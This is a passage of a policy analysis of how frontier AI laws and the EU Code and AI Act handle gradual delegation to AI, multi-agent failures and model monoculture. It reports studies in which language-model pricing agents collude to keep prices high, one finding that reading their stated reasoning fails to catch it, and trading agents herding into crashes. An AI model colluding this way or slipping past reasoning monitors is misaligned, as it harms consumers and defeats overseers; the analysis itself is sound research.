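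By year 10, a lawyer might argue that the agency has lost control of the model because the agency cannot function without it. The text gives this argument little support, because it refers to a model "evading" control and this model has followed every instruction. Managers willingly gave it each new task and still have the legal power to take any of them back. If the agency were federal, the exclusion for lawful federal activity would also apply. The results are the same under the New York and Illinois acts.

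### Why the state would receive no report

California's SB 53 bases its reporting system on events. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a report must give the date of the critical safety incident and the reasons it qualifies as one. The benefits agency could give a date for every contract and retirement, but none of these is a critical safety incident.

The developer can see that a customer is sending more requests, but it may not know whether a caseworker reads the answers. Members of the public can send their own reports to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A claimant who complained about the agency's growing dependence on AI would still have to identify an incident.

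A death might not count as a reportable incident. Suppose that in year 9 a disabled claimant dies after the model wrongly stops a payment. SB 53 makes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death" reportable but does not define loss of control. The phrase most naturally describes a model that its operators cannot direct or stop, and the agency can do both. Even if a court read the phrase more broadly, the report would cover one death and one bad decision, and Cal OES would learn little about the previous eight years.

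The EU Code could more easily require a report of the death. A signatory must report within 10 days of learning that its model was directly or indirectly involved in an incident that led to a death. It must also report certain infringements of fundamental rights, so a wrongful refusal could be reportable even if nobody died. But the gradual transfer of decisions to the model would not by itself be an incident under the Code either.

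### What the EU Code offers

The Code's planning duties are more promising because they apply without an incident. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes economic security and democratic processes among its examples. Gradual delegation grows with a model's reach and may be hard to reverse, and both features count towards a systemic risk. Signatories recognise that identifying systemic risks should take into account "the extrapolation of current adoption rates". A signatory that followed this principle would have to consider what might happen if many more agencies used its model in the same way.

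A provider could still conclude that gradual delegation is not a systemic risk stemming from its model. An official could argue that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities because only the most advanced models can replace a caseworker's judgment in unusual cases, but the provider could answer that cheaper models will soon do the same work. Each provider also assesses only its own model, which may contribute little to a change across society. If it withdrew that model, an agency using it could buy another.

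Signatories must always assess loss of control, but in the Code this means losing control of *a model*. A society could keep control of every model and still lose influence over its agencies and companies. Conversely, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. The Code's mandatory assessment is therefore a poor guide to whether people still have a say in how institutions treat them.

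### Why human oversight of each system does not limit the total

The EU AI Act also has rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. These rules will apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027.

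They would probably start to matter in year 3 of the example. A system that only drafts letters is likely to fall outside the high-risk category because it performs a preparatory task, and the category does not generally cover ordinary tax administration. Once the model recommended or made decisions on benefit claims, the agency would need trained staff with the authority to overrule it.

But Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they decide anything themselves. The exception is for systems that identify someone from biometric data such as a face, where at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for stopping a benefit. Article 14 also applies to each system separately and does not limit how many systems an agency uses or what share of its decisions they make. An agency could therefore comply fully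 while delegating almost all of its decisions to AI.

Oversight may also get worse as delegation grows. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. The agency's caseload is part of that context, since a reviewer with less than five minutes per file will usually accept the model's answer, however well the provider has explained automation bias. New reviewers who have never decided a claim themselves will also find errors harder to spot.

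In year 10, the agency still has the stop button that Article 14 requires, but pressing it would leave 20 people to make 2 million decisions a year. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory oversight as a stopgap because an organisation that keeps people involved bears costs that its competitors can avoid. A public agency has no direct competitors, but it has a budget, and legislators may ask why it employs people to check a system that is usually right.

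EU data protection law gives individuals a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards, and the right protects one claimant at a time.

### How much people already delegate

Public evidence on delegation comes mostly from AI companies' data on how people use their products, which covers public agencies poorly. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users handed its Claude models a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. Among businesses that had connected their own software to Claude, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half on the consumer product. By November 2025, use of the consumer product had shifted back slightly towards collaboration. The figures do not separate important decisions from minor chores such as reformatting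 a spreadsheet.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring lost influence. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "situational disempowerment", the risk that users form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. This potential became more common over time in conversations that users submitted as feedback, though the cause is uncertain. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which suggests that customer satisfaction will not reliably correct the problem.

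The study does not treat relying on AI as harmful in itself, because someone can defer to good advice and remain in charge. It does describe how individual use could lead to the larger scenario. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. Important work would then drift away from what people want while humans were still nominally doing it.

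The usage data show that people delegate a substantial amount of work to AI, but not that institutions have become less responsive as a result. Expert opinion does not supply that evidence either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts. One anonymous participant guessed that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, or 5% with practical mitigations, and gave gradual disempowerment as part of the reason.

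### Whether markets and voters would correct the problem

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, argues that people would keep their economic power even if they earned no wages. Some people would own the companies and machines, so the income would still go to humans, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Human consumers would have the money to decide which culture succeeded. The people running governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and they would have AI advisers to warn them of danger. The essay concludes that extreme concentration of power among a few people is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. It guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

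This is a good objection to the most extreme version of the thesis, but it offers little comfort to most people. The essay accepts that only a small fraction of humans would own much capital. Taxing AI to support everyone else would help, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden to the state. People would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes and labour. The frontier laws would also find both outcomes equally hard to reach if nobody broke the law and no incident occurred.

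The essay also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make better decisions and help them get more of what they want. The benefits agency's claimants, for example, get faster and more accurate answers. Whether the handover is a catastrophe depends on whether people could change course later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. By that test, the agency's handover is not a catastrophe in year 5, and perhaps not in year 10, because the state could still hire and train new caseworkers, though at great expense.

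A gradual problem should also give people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the problem but leaving out feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička argues that their scenario shows society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict and unexpected reversals. People react to what they believe a technology will do. The frontier laws are an early reaction of this kind, and fear of AI could also provoke strikes and new political movements well before AI replaces most workers.

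Australia's Robodebt scheme partly supports both sides. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a crude automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Members of an appeals tribunal found such debts unlawful, campaigners and journalists publicised them, and the government dropped the calculation after a court challenge. This correction took years and relied on people who knew the rules well enough to recognise the error. In the example, the model decides first appeals by year 7, and few people outside the agency may still know the rules that well by year 10.

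Qureshi raised a similar objection with Hadshar, that voters who had fought for political rights would be outraged to lose them. Hadshar agreed that people would not want this outcome but gave several reasons why they might fail to prevent it. Change could be too fast for institutions to follow, wars or unemployment could distract the public, and rising incomes could make people less inclined to resist. These reasons are plausible, but none of them shows that resistance would fail.

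In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, an economist calls the thesis one of the smarter arguments but remains "very far from convinced" and asks when humans were ever in control. The thesis only requires humans to have had some influence they could lose, not full control. The history of strikes and elections supports that weaker claim.

### Whether the thesis is testable, and whether economic policy is enough

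A sceptic can also object that the thesis is hard to falsify. If wages and elections keep working, a supporter can say the decline has not started. If AI makes people better off, the supporter can say those people have not noticed what they are losing. Without a date or a threshold, the thesis is compatible with almost any near-term evidence.

Evidence could weaken the thesis, for example if governments that automated heavily stayed just as responsive to their citizens, or if organisations regularly took important work back from AI. Testing for either requires measurements over many years, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers lack good reference points. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in armed forces, where small reductions in human control may go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority.

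Some critics accept the danger but think a law on frontier models is the wrong way to address it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to displaced workers who cannot afford basic needs, and finds that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and supports people. This is largely right, because a developer's safety framework can do little about how many caseworkers a state employs, while the state's budget and its rules on administrative appeals can do a lot.

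However, economic policy mainly replaces lost income, and even a generous payment gives its recipient no influence over the agency that pays it. Policymakers would also need to know how much decision-making had been handed to AI, and the frontier laws do not require anyone to find out.

### What a law could require someone to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking its role in culture and government. These measures would show broad trends, but a legislator could not use them to determine whether a particular agency could still function without AI. Counting the decisions an agency delegates would be easy but misleading, since an agency that delegates 80% of its decisions and can take them back may be in less danger than one that delegates 40% and cannot.

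A more useful indicator is recovery capacity, meaning how long an organisation would need to resume its essential decisions without the model and how many it could make in the meantime. The benefits agency could test this once a year by switching off the model in one office for a week. In the year 3 test, experienced caseworkers might handle most of the claims. By year 10, the agency might find that it would need years to recruit and train enough people.

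The same law could require a test of whether human review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance methods cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective, partly because that depends on how people behave. An auditor could get some direct evidence by placing files with known errors among those that staff review. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 errors in year 3 and only 30 in year 9, the legislature would know that their approval had become weak evidence that a file was correct, even though they could still override the model.

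The duty would have to fall mainly on deployers, because these tests need the agency's staff and records, and only the agency can find out how it would cope without the model. The three state acts regulate developers, who could at most report how much organisations in each sector use their models. Participants in the expert study disagreed about who is responsible. One placed responsibility primarily on users, while another gave developers a larger share because they decide how much human autonomy their designs preserve.

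Nobody yet knows how much recovery capacity is too little, and the answer would differ between a benefits office and a museum. A law could therefore begin by requiring large public agencies to publish their test results each year, without setting a minimum. The tests would cost money and delay some claims, but they would show a decline while the agency still had staff who could train replacements.

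## Systems from several developers interact and cause harm together

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions between AI systems. The harm can be serious even if each system works as its developer intended. AI agents already trade shares and set prices, sometimes in competition with agents that run on another company's model. An agency cannot easily test how its own model behaves among the models other organisations use.

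### How safe systems can fail as a group

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide these failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it.
- Conflict: agents with different goals reach a result that they could have improved for at least one of them without making any other worse off.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

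Researchers ran a small experiment on miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each model had correctly learned a rule that works if everyone follows it.

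Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents pursue their users' interests more effectively at other people's expense. In one test they cite, language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases.

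The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely. Some arise between agents, which may hold private information, lack trust in one another and face competitive pressures that reward aggressive behaviour. Others affect the whole network. Small changes can spread through it, agents can react to one another in a feedback loop, and attackers have more points of entry. A group may also have abilities that none of its members has. For example, a criminal could divide a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model.

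### Why models from different developers make similar mistakes

Using several developers' models in a market makes it safer only if the models' mistakes are unrelated and so tend to cancel out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each trade, they set aside the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and checked whether the rest was correlated across models.

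It was, and more strongly for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models had the same provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a company gains little protection by using a model from a different developer than its competitors use.

The mathematics shows why adding more models does not solve the problem. Suppose the remaining part of each model's trades has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ. With N models, the variance of their average is:

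(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for a very large group, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Three models would then have a combined variance of about 0.014, about twice that of three independent models.

Similar behaviour can also help. In simulated markets, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every agent received the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Each market contained only one family of models, so these results do not show how models from rival developers would affect one another.

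In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested one model from each of three rival developers: OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three models sold their entire holding of a stock after a single fake headline. When Wang and Saxena put 400 agents that decided in this way into a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell made a crash the size of the one in 2010 worse, deepening the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

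### Experiments on price collusion

Autonomous algorithmic collusion means that algorithms keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that older pricing algorithms, which learned by trial and error, often needed long training and could be exploited by competitors. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Fish and colleagues showed in 2025 that agents based on language models also collude, may do so sooner, and continue when researchers reword their instructions.

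Keppo and colleagues then tested whether collusion persists when the sellers differ. Their agents repeatedly set prices without knowing how demand worked, and received figures for their own sales and profits after each round. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
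| Two agents, one with less data on its competitor's prices | 7% |
| One patient language model and one older learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion usually weakened when the sellers differed, and it largely disappeared with five sellers. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. The main tests used language models from a single developer, so they don't show how much a mix of developers would reduce collusion.

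Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading agents' written reasoning is not enough by itself to catch collusion. They tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and the model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its actual decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010, partly because several firms' trading programs interacted. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

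High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's algorithm sold faster when trading volume rose, and *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this feedback loop.

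At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price stabilised and soon began to recover, but some individual stocks kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. By 3:08 p.m., most securities had returned to normal prices, according to the regulators' report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

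Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit." Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An inspector looking for unusual behaviour at any one of these firms might therefore have found nothing wrong.

### Three developers and $1.5 billion of spoiled food

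Suppose that supermarkets and wholesalers buy chilled food through AI agents, which run on frontier models from three large developers, A, B and C. C released its model last. One morning a storm warning sets off this sequence:

1. Agents on A's model order $100 million more food than usual.
2. Warehouse stocks fall. Agents on B's model track stocks, and order another $300 million.
3. Wholesale prices rise. Agents on C's model track prices, and order another $500 million.
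4. Agents on A's model treat the low stocks and high prices as proof of a shortage, and order another $600 million.

Suppliers' automated systems ship all the orders overnight. The storm misses, shoppers buy their usual amount, and $1.5 billion of food spoils. In A's own tests, the other buyers behaved like people, and the same warning led to only the first $100 million of orders.

The loss is large enough to meet the state definitions because food counts as tangible property. A repeat of the flash crash might not qualify, since a fall in the value of equity does not count. One day's buying in one market is also plausibly a single incident. The remaining elements of the definitions apply to each developer separately.

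| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra orders by its customers' agents | $700 million | $300 million | $500 million |
| Foreseeable and material risk? | Arguable | Arguable | Stronger case |
| Material contribution? | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Conduct on the list? | No | No | No |

All three developers could have known that customers used their models for bulk buying, and published experiments had warned about feedback between agents. But A and B could not have tested their models against C's before release, because C's was not yet available. C could have paid for access to the other two models and run all three together, although it would still have had to guess what instructions customers gave their agents. The acts do not specify how precisely a developer must be able to foresee the harm, so A and B could say they foresaw some waste but nothing close to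 $1 billion.

No single developer's models ordered $1 billion of food, but that probably does not matter, because the threshold applies to the total damage. B has the best defence, since C's agents might have reacted to A's first orders anyway. Each developer could also blame the other two, and New York's act expressly preserves that defence.

The conduct list keeps this case outside the definition. Ordering too much food is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a listed crime, even if nobody supervises it. Every agent followed its instructions, like the model in the benefits agency, and each supermarket could have switched off its own, although a lawyer might argue that the *group* of agents was out of control because no company could have stopped all of them. Reading "a frontier model" to include several models would not change the result, because the models together still did nothing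 on the list.

The list could apply if the three models had instead carried out a cyberattack, with each performing one step unsupervised. The developers would then argue about which model had engaged in the attack. The definition can therefore cover some harms that involve several models, but not those that result from acts that are each lawful on their own.

Price collusion would fall outside frontier AI laws for more than one reason. If customers would have spent $10 billion a year at competitive prices, a 22% price increase could cost them up to $2.2 billion a year. That money might count as lost property, but a year of high prices is hardly a single incident, and charging a high price is not theft or extortion. Competition law only partly fills this gap. In the United States and the EU, it forbids sellers to coordinate prices by agreement but generally lets each seller adapt independently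 to its competitors' prices, so pricing agents that never communicate could stay within the law.

### Why nobody has to examine the whole system

The three state acts regulate one developer at a time. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, even the reporting duty covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Developer A does not have to find out how developer B's model responds to a shortage. The supermarkets that let their agents place unlimited orders are deployers, so they have no duties under the acts.

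In California, Cal OES receives reports from every frontier developer, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This makes it the state body best placed to notice a pattern across companies. But the spoiled food is not a critical safety incident, so nobody would have to report it. Illinois's yearly audit also covers one developer at a time.

Making each developer's existing tests stricter might not help. Ross and colleagues argue that good individual models can behave badly together in ways that "no individual evaluation can detect". Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers coordinate their safety tests, with government help because commercial secrecy could discourage cooperation. They also point to public maps of which products depend on which models. Joint testing has practical limits because ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups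 of three, even before anyone varies the instructions or adds more agents. Testers would have to choose the combinations most common in important markets, and only deployers or a regulator could tell them which those are.

### What the EU Code adds

The EU Code comes closer to covering this scenario, because it lists collusion, conflict and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission's text also recognises that assessments should cover other software that a model may be integrated into, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. The potential to set off a chain reaction counts towards treating a risk as systemic. The Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods, but does not require them to test their models together.

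Each signatory still decides which risks stem from *its* model. It could exclude the food scenario by arguing that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The flash crash supports this argument because very simple algorithms were enough to cause it. The AI Office could respond with Ross and colleagues' finding that models behave more alike as they become more capable. Neither argument is decisive. The finding concerns trading, and nobody has shown it holds for buying food.

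The Code is more useful after harm has occurred. Its reporting rules, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), cover serious harm to property in which a signatory's model was directly or indirectly involved. A, B and C would each have 15 days from learning of their model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial report, including the chain of events. A later report would analyse which of the model's outputs contributed. The Office could then combine the three accounts, which no single developer could do. But each developer must first learn that its model was involved, and A might not know that its model had placed the orders. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check media reports and make it easier for customers to report incidents.

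### Liability, circuit breakers and supervisors

Other areas of law already deal with harm that has several causes. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can recover the full loss from any one of the parties legally responsible for it, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. California keeps this rule for economic losses such as spoiled food, but limits liability for pain and suffering to each defendant's own share. C might have to pay for everything if A and B went bankrupt, which would give it a reason to find out how its model behaves alongside theirs.

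However, the rule helps only once a claimant has shown that a developer is legally responsible for the harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that neither the developer nor the user may be liable if neither should reasonably have expected the harm. The supermarkets also bought the food themselves, through their own agents, and their contracts may limit what they can claim. (Market-share liability addresses a different problem, in which a claimant cannot identify whose product caused the harm.)

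Circuit breakers can limit the damage before anyone knows who is responsible. For most of the trading day, US exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. They also have a separate pause for individual stocks. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, explains that such halts give information time to spread and may prevent panic selling. A food wholesale platform could similarly hold new orders for an hour once the day's total reached $400 million above normal. In the example, this would have stopped the buying after the second step.

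A circuit breaker has to suit the agents it is meant to stop. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the exchange pause for large stocks never started in 300 runs with a fake headline. Two controls outside the model prevented the damage. One froze orders automatically, without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set strict limits on losses. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found no description of an automatic freeze like this in any of them.

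Supervisors who can see the whole market can identify a cause that no participant could see. Kirilenko and colleagues could study the flash crash in detail because the exchange had recorded every futures trade and the accounts involved. Regulators still took almost five months to publish their full explanation, partly because US stock trading was spread over many venues. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the creation of a single database of orders in US stocks and options. In the food example, no authority would have comparable records of which AI models placed the orders.

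### Whether deployers and sector regulators are better placed

An opponent of wider duties for developers could argue that deployers and industry regulators should be responsible for multi-agent risk. A supermarket knows what its purchasing agent is for and can limit how much it spends. Wang and Saxena's most effective controls were outside the model, where a deployer or broker can install them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the main factors that weakened collusion were the agents' instructions and their access to data, and deployers usually control both. Financial regulators also have the expertise and legal powers to act. The Bank of England warned in 2026 that AI agents could cause a market meltdown, and in June members of the US Congress questioned the head of the SEC about herding by trading agents.

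This is a strong argument where a capable regulator exists, and spending limits should be the deployer's responsibility. But even banks, which are heavily regulated, may not be well prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures. Food buying has no equivalent of a stock exchange that can pause the whole market, and agents can carry a shock from one industry into another with a different regulator.

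Deployers also cannot do much about similarities between models. If training makes capable models behave alike, a supermarket that switches from one developer's model to another's may keep most of the risk. Only the developers can change the training, and only they can tell an authority how widely each industry uses their models. In a workable division of tasks, deployers would cap and log what their agents do, and developers would give a public body their usage figures and access to their models, so that it could combine the figures and test the models together. The state acts do not assign any of these tasks.

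## One model's fault repeats across thousands of organisations

When many organisations rely on the same AI model, they can fail at the same time even if their systems never interact. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The term also covers the use of different models that tend to make the same mistakes. A flaw in a popular model could affect every bank, hospital or factory that uses it, and each would see only its own share of the damage.

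### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than any one firm's staff but gives every firm the same ranking.

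When all firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next name on the same list the first firm used. A good candidate whom the algorithm underrates doesn't get the fresh judgment that the second firm's own staff would have given, so nobody corrects the mistake.

In one numerical example, three firms choose among four candidates whose quality varies randomly between 0 and 1. The algorithm is somewhat more accurate than the staff. For each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order, the algorithm is half as likely to produce a ranking, while the staff are 0.57 times as likely to produce it. The average quality of the people hired is 0.551 if every firm uses the algorithm and 0.552 if every firm uses its staff. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the others choose, so they all adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if they had all used their staff. In another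 example, with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%.

These losses are small, and under one standard model of ranking they disappear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in the hiring markets it models, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A slight decline in the quality of hiring is not a catastrophe under any of the frontier laws. But the result explains why competition may not prevent monoculture, since each firm can have a good reason to choose the same algorithm as everyone else. A catastrophe would require a sudden fault in that shared algorithm.

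### Whether different companies' models fail differently

An obvious precaution is for organisations to use models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models make different mistakes. They compared pairs of models only on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly, so that agreement on correct answers would not count.

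Across 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

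Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms made unrelated choices, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this difference is reasonable, since good models should agree on which applicants are unsuitable.

Random guessing is also a low baseline, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 models it tested were marked wrong, in some cases because the test itself was wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers include.

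So the percentages from these quizzes may not apply to other work, although Ross and colleagues found a similar link in trading between capability and correlated errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. It recommends measuring how similarly the models behave, then checking whether that similarity predicts the failures that matter.

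### The same average loss, with billion-dollar days

Suppose a thousand deployers use AI for the same task, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of a failure that costs $2 million. If the failures are independent, an average of one deployer fails each day, so the expected loss is $2 million a day. A day with ten or more failures would occur about once in 25,000 years. A loss of more than $1 billion in one day would take at least 501 failures, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^1,200.

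Suppose instead that all thousand deployers use one model, and that the only possible failure is a fault in that model that hits them all at once. Each deployer still has a 0.1% chance of failure per day, and the expected total loss is still $2 million a day. But the losses now all fall on the same day, so on average one day in 1,000 brings a $2 billion loss and the rest bring none. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 31%.

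Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Even if only a tenth of each deployer's risk came from the shared fault, billion-dollar losses in a single day would no longer be practically impossible.

| Share of each deployer's risk that comes from the common fault | Average loss per day | Days that cost more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | Practically never |
| One tenth | $2 million | About once in 27 years |
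| All | $2 million | About once in 2.7 years |

A single deployer faces the same risk in all three rows, so it cannot tell, even from a careful assessment of its own losses, whether a thousand others would fail on the same day. Only someone who can see many deployers at once, such as the developer, an insurer or a regulator, can detect the difference.

### The $2 billion day under the state definitions

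Suppose the deployers are factories that use a frontier model to control industrial ovens. The developer updates the model, and the new version treats Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. Each factory loses $2 million of goods and machinery before its staff can shut the ovens down.

The company is a covered developer, its model contributed materially to the damage, and $2 billion of ruined goods and machinery is well above the property threshold. Software companies have known for decades that a bad update can fail everywhere at once, which weakens any defence that nobody foresaw this particular mistake. A 31% yearly chance of such a loss would also be hard to call immaterial.

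Whether this is a "single incident" is arguable. The developer could count a thousand incidents, one at each factory. The factories could answer that one update caused all the damage on one morning, and that the definition refers to an incident "involving a frontier model", and only one model was involved. Insurance disputes often raise a similar question, and most American courts count occurrences by cause rather than by number of victims, which favours the factories. Their argument would be weaker if the fault had lain dormant and struck different factories over several months, or if several developers' models had made the same mistake.

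The conduct list excludes this case however a court counts the harm. Overheating an oven by mistake is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a listed crime, and the model did not evade anyone's control, since staff could switch it off. The list would still exclude the case if the ovens had accidentally killed 60 workers.

If the factories cited the Legislature's findings in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a court couldn't use them to add an item to the list, because they are only a general statement of concern. They mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but their only example of a malfunction is loss of control. The New York and Illinois acts have the same list, so the developer would not have to report the event in any of the three states.

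If a thief found a prompt that made every company's copy of the model transfer money, and the model did so without meaningful supervision, the conduct would match the definition's item on theft. The definition could therefore cover a weakness that someone exploits to steal $2 billion, but not an accident in which the same model destroys $2 billion of property.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

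The closest real precedent involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the update was live for only 78 minutes and no attacker was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

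CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the program, one of which expected 21 inputs while the other supplied 20. The mismatch went unnoticed at first because neither the tests nor the first few updates of this type made the program check the 21st input. The update of 19 July did, so the program tried to read data that was not there and crashed the computer.

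Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 large US companies it examined and cost them $5.4 billion directly, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Parametrix has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells insurance against such outages. Average losses ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which it had data. Most of the services it timed recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

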